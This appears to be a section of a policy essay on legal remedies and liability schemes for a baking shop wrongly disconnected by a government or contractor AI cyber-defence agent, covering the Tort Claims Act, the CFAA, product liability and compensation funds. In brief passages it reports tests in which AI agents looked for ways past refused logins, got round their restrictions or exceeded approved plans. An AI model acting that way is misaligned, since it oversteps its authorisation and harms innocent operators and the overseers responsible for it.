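If an FBI system disconnected the shop, the main route to compensation would be the Federal Tort Claims Act. Governments are normally immune from lawsuits, but the Act lets people sue the United States for harm that federal employees cause on the job, under the same state law that would apply to a private person. Its most important exception bars claims over choices that officials make using their own judgement.

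*Martin v. United States* tested how far this "discretionary-function exception" goes. Before dawn on 18 October 2017, FBI agents looking for a gang member broke down the door of the wrong house in Atlanta. They set off a stun grenade and pointed guns at Trina Martin and Toi Cliatt while Martin's seven-year-old son screamed from another room. The agents apologised and left for the right house. The lead agent blamed the mistake on a personal GPS device.

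The family sued and lost in the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that in June 2025 a unanimous Supreme Court rejected one of the government's defences, that the Constitution shields federal officers who follow federal policy. But the Court held that a provision allowing lawsuits over certain deliberate wrongs by law enforcement officers does not override the discretionary-function exception. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the exception applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, doubted that Congress had meant to protect mistakes of this kind, because choosing the wrong door is not a policy decision.

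On 7 October 2026 the appeals court ruled that the exception protects the government, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026). The three judges did so reluctantly. *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges* (Manins, 2026) reports that the judges called their court's earlier decisions "a mess" that prevents most lawsuits over wrong-house raids, apparently contrary to what Congress intended. They urged the full court to reconsider those decisions, and the family's lawyers said they would ask it to.

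The baking shop's chances look poor by comparison. If officials exercise protected judgement when they decide how to find a house, they probably also do so when they decide how to check a domain. The shop might do better in Ohio, which is outside the territory of the court that ruled on the raid, because other appeals courts have taken different views. Its best argument would be that the FBI had a specific rule, for example that staff must count the websites at an address before blocking it, and someone ignored it. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the exception does not protect employees who disregard a mandatory instruction.

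This gives agencies an incentive to keep the safety rules for their AI defenders vague. An agency that writes precise rules is easier to sue when someone breaks them, while one that tells staff to take "appropriate care" keeps its immunity. Congress could remove the incentive by making the government pay for wrongful takedowns whether or not anyone broke a rule.

Other parts of the Act would also make the shop's claim difficult. The Act covers the negligence of employees, and software is not an employee, so the shop would have to find a person who had been careless in approving, configuring or supervising the system. The shop would have no claim if everyone had been careful and the system still went wrong, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the Act does not allow liability without fault. The Act also excludes claims for libel, which would matter to an owner whose site displayed an accusation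 like the one at mooo.com, and for interference with contracts, which would matter to a shop whose customers cancelled their orders. Another exception bars many claims over property that law enforcement officers have detained. A Portuguese hotel could not use the Act for harm it suffered in Portugal.

The shop may also have trouble finding a lawyer. The Act limits a lawyer's fee to 25 per cent of a court award, which would be $1,875 if the shop recovered everything. Few lawyers would sue the federal government for that amount. A group of 300 businesses would be a more attractive client, but the businesses would first have to find one another.

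An owner could instead sue the responsible official personally. The appeals court let the Atlanta family do this, overturning a decision that had given the lead agent immunity. Manins reports that the judges noted three houses and a cross street between the right address and the wrong one, and that the agent had thrown away the GPS device without explaining why. The judges said a reasonable jury could find that the agent had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake. An official who did not look at the evidence before letting an AI system disable a domain might deserve the same criticism.

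The Supreme Court first allowed people to claim damages from federal officers for violating the Constitution in a 1971 case about a home search. But since 1980 it has refused every request to extend that right to new situations, and a website takedown would be one. Personal liability is also a poor incentive, because it puts the risk on the official whose name is on the approval, who may respond by refusing to approve anything, while the agency that bought the system and set its limits pays nothing.

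### A contractor under the August programme

If an AI agent run by a company in the August programme disabled the server that hosts the baking shop, the shop could consider suing the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims as well as prosecutions. The Act explicitly counts revenue lost through an interruption of service, which helps the shop considerably. Losses must usually reach $5,000 within a year, and the shop's $7,500 would be enough.

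The company would answer that the Act's untested exemption for law enforcement covered its work. It could also rely on a 1940 Supreme Court decision that protects contractors who carry out validly authorised government instructions. Both defences are strongest if the agent stayed within the approved plan. If the plan itself named the wrong server, the company could blame the officials, and the government could argue that choosing targets was discretionary, leaving the shop with nobody to sue. The shop would have a better claim if the agent had exceeded its instructions, although the company might then argue that it never intended to enter that server.

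The shop may be able to hold the government responsible for the contractor. The Federal Tort Claims Act normally excludes contractors' mistakes, but courts make an exception when the government controls the details of how a contractor works. The White House memorandum requires "complete oversight and control" of the companies' performance. Officials included that language partly to bring the companies under the government's legal authority, but the shop's lawyer could cite it as evidence of such control. The shop would still have to overcome the discretionary-function exception.

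The government may demand a bond of at least $1 million from each company. A company forfeits the bond for breaking its contract, whether or not the breach harms anyone. If it disconnected a hundred innocent shops while following an approved plan exactly, it could keep its money. The memorandum does not say that any of the forfeited money goes to victims, and it states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

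The bond could also discourage honest reporting. A company must report when it has gone beyond an approved operation, but its report might be the evidence that costs it the $1 million. The programme's procedures could reduce this problem by returning most of the bond to companies that report quickly and repair the damage. The procedures could also direct forfeited money to the people who were harmed, if the law allows it.

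Steptoe warns that the programme could expose participating companies to unforeseen liabilities. CSIS reports that companies have repeatedly raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in policy discussions, particularly over operations that cause unintended harm. The present arrangement leaves companies unsure whether they are protected and victims unsure whether anyone will pay them.

### The company that built the AI

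The firm running the defender may have bought its model from someone else. If the model is at fault, the shop might want to sue the developer for selling a defective product. American product liability law sometimes lets people recover for injuries and damaged property without proving carelessness, but it generally excludes purely financial losses such as lost sales. Courts may be willing to treat AI as a product, since a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in 2025, but that case concerned a teenager's death. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would not help either, because it rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

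The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim compensation under it for injuries, some property damage and lost personal data. A company cannot claim, and neither can a shopkeeper who has lost only business income.

Developers and operators can prevent different mistakes. Only the developer can retrain a model that tends to look for a way past a refused login, as the agents did in Irregular's tests. The operator decides whether that model may touch other people's servers, how many it may touch in an hour and whether anyone is watching. It seems reasonable for the operator to pay the victim first, since the victim can more easily find out who disabled the server than whose model was involved. The operator could then recover some of the money from the developer, though the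 developer's terms may exclude this and a small operator has little power to negotiate them.

Although the industry calls these systems agents, American agency law regards a program as a tool of whoever uses it. An employer normally has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, but not for harm they cause while pursuing some purpose of their own. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, its operator could argue that a system that broke its instructions had been acting on its own account.

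A small Canadian case shows how this rule helps victims. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The same reasoning should help the baking shop, but even if the defender is treated as a tool, the shop would often still have to show that someone used it carelessly.

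### Whether anyone is to blame

Some philosophers think autonomous systems can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The behaviour of a machine that learns depends on what it has learned, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully foresee it. It would therefore be unfair to blame them, and there is no point in blaming the machine. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create this problem, and that using them in war is wrong because someone must be answerable for each death.

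The baking shop's case could fit the argument. Suppose the shop's stock-control program contacts its website every ten minutes, and the defender mistakes this for a bot's regular signals. Suppose also that the developer had tested the model on thousands of harmless sites, the operator had run a trial, and the supervisor on duty had no reason to suspect that one of the night's forty takedowns was a mistake. Then none of them was obviously careless, and none could have predicted that this shop would be harmed.

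The usual view is that whoever gave the system its authority remains responsible for its use, even if they couldn't predict which shop it would disconnect. An operator that knows that about one takedown in a hundred will be wrong has chosen to impose that risk on strangers, much as a company does when it sends out lorries knowing that some will crash. On this view, standing authority concentrates responsibility on the person who grants it, because that one decision replaces hundreds of individual approvals.

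This reply is stronger when the authorising person could have foreseen the *kind* of mistake. It is convincing for mistakes involving shared addresses, hacked sites and newly opened businesses, which have all caused trouble before, but weaker for behaviour that nobody has observed in any system. However, fewer and fewer failures are truly surprising. After the tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, an operator could hardly claim that an agent's attempt to get round its restrictions was unforeseeable.

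A more serious difficulty is that several people usually share the decision. One official approves the class of takedowns, a manager decides how many reviewers to hire, and an engineer sets the threshold for action. Each can say that the others contributed more. The blame then often falls on the human closest to the automated system, who had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A reviewer with nine seconds for each takedown is in that position, and the people who decided that nine seconds was enough should take most of the blame.

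Courts can assign legal liability even if philosophers disagree about who is to blame. Employers already pay for their employees' mistakes even when the employers did nothing wrong. The same rule could apply to operators of AI defenders, so that the shop gets its $7,500 even if nobody acted badly. Compensation does not fully replace blame, because a company can treat damages as an ordinary business expense and change nothing. The shop's owner may also want someone to admit the mistake and explain it.

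### Four ways to divide the cost

A liability rule determines who pays for mistakes and how hard operators try to avoid them. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 takedowns a year and 1 per cent of them disconnect innocent shops, each of which loses $7,500, for a total of $750,000. An additional check would cost $30 per takedown, or $300,000 a year, and would prevent 80 of the 100 mistakes. It would save the shops $600,000, twice what it costs, so the company ought to use it.

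#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the company pays for every wrongful takedown, even if it was careful. Using the check would still save it money, because it would pay $450,000 ($300,000 for the checking and $150,000 to the remaining 20 shops) instead of $750,000. A negligence rule could also persuade the company to use the check, if courts would consider it careless to skip it. But the remaining 20 shops would get nothing, and any shop that sued would need the company's logs and an expert to show what had gone wrong inside the system. Strict liability spares victims that expense, which is a good reason to prefer it for software whose mistakes are hard to explain.

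The incentive works only if the victims make claims. If one shop in ten discovered what happened and claimed compensation, the company would pay $75,000 without the check and $315,000 with it, so it would save money by skipping the check. In this example, the check saves money only if more than half of the victims claim. Many victims of Italy's piracy blocks apparently never learned the cause, so a strict liability law without a duty to notify victims would probably achieve little.

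Strict liability can also lead companies to stop making useful takedowns. If each correct takedown prevents $10,000 of harm, the company's 9,900 correct takedowns prevent $99 million of harm a year, mostly to other people. A company that earns nothing from takedowns would rather stop than pay $450,000 a year for checks and compensation, and the public would lose far more than the shops gained. Governments could address this by paying companies for takedowns, so that the companies that pay for mistakes also receive some of the benefit.

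#### Compulsory insurance

Victims will recover little from a liable company that cannot pay. A start-up whose agent disconnects a domain that a million people use could go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money, and an insurer could require expiry times, caps and a working stop control before offering cover. The company would still have a reason to be careful if its premium rose with its record of mistakes. With a flat premium, it would again spend $300,000 on the additional check without saving any money.

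Insurers may find this risk hard to price. They do best when accidents are frequent and unconnected, like car crashes. If fifty companies use the same model, one flaw could cause thousands of wrongful takedowns in an afternoon, and the claims would arrive together. Insurers might respond by setting low limits or refusing to cover takedowns of shared infrastructure. If no insurer will cover an action at a reasonable price, it is probably too risky to automate.

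#### A compensation fund

A fund could pay victims without a lawsuit. The United States already has one for people injured by certain vaccines, financed by a tax on each dose. In the example, a takedown causes an average of $15 of harm if the company uses the additional check and $75 if it does not. If each company's levy matched its own record, the check would cut the total cost of a takedown from $75 to $45, so companies would still have an incentive to be careful. A uniform levy or a taxpayer-financed fund would pay the shops but remove that incentive.

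Money seized from criminals is another possible source of compensation. Mondaq's *White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order* reports that the president ordered the Justice Department in March 2026 to recommend a programme that would use money seized from attackers to compensate victims of cybercrime. Congress could let victims of wrongful takedowns apply too, since their losses also come from the fight against those criminals. But they would compete with the cybercrime victims for the money, and the amount available would depend on how much the authorities seized. A careless operator would pay nothing unless the fund could recover the money from it.

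#### Immunity

CSIS proposes that Congress give companies in the August programme blanket legal protection at first, then reconsider after one year which protections are "healthy and necessary". The argument for this is that companies will not volunteer for government work that might bankrupt them or send their staff to prison. Small companies, which the programme is meant to attract, can least afford the legal costs of a test case. A year's protection would let the programme begin while Congress works out something better.

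But blanket immunity makes the additional check purely an expense for companies, and it would apply in the first year, when they have the least experience and their AI agents have the shortest record. Congress might not learn much from that year either, because lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can obtain logs and force companies to explain their mistakes. If nobody can sue, a lack of claims after a year would not show that nobody was harmed. Temporary protections also tend to gain supporters who want to keep them.

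| Scheme | Who pays the shop | Incentive to be careful | Incentive to act at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The operator | Strong if most victims claim | Weak if others get the benefit |
| Compulsory insurance | The operator's insurer | Strong only if premiums follow the record | Better, because costs are predictable |
| Compensation fund | Operators through a levy, or the public | Depends on whether careless operators pay more | Strong if the levy is low |
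| Blanket immunity | Nobody | Weak | Strong, including for careless operators |

#### Protection with conditions

Congress could protect companies from lawsuits without leaving victims unpaid. Someone injured by a federal employee's ordinary negligence on the job must already sue the United States instead of the employee. The government could take the place of participating companies in the same way and pay the victims of their mistakes. Congress would need to set aside the discretionary-function exception for these claims, because it could otherwise leave victims unpaid.

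A company would keep its protection only if it followed the approved plan, ran the required checks, preserved its logs and notified the people it disconnected. Otherwise, the government would still pay the victims but could recover the money from the company. The SAFETY Act of 2002 is a partial precedent. It limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology to the amount of insurance the government requires them to carry.

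This would cost taxpayers money, and officials might approve risky operations too easily if the payments came from someone else's budget. Charging each payment to the department that approved the operation would help. The baking shop's owner could then send a single $7,500 claim to one office, with the sales records attached, and the government and its contractor would settle between themselves whose mistake it was.
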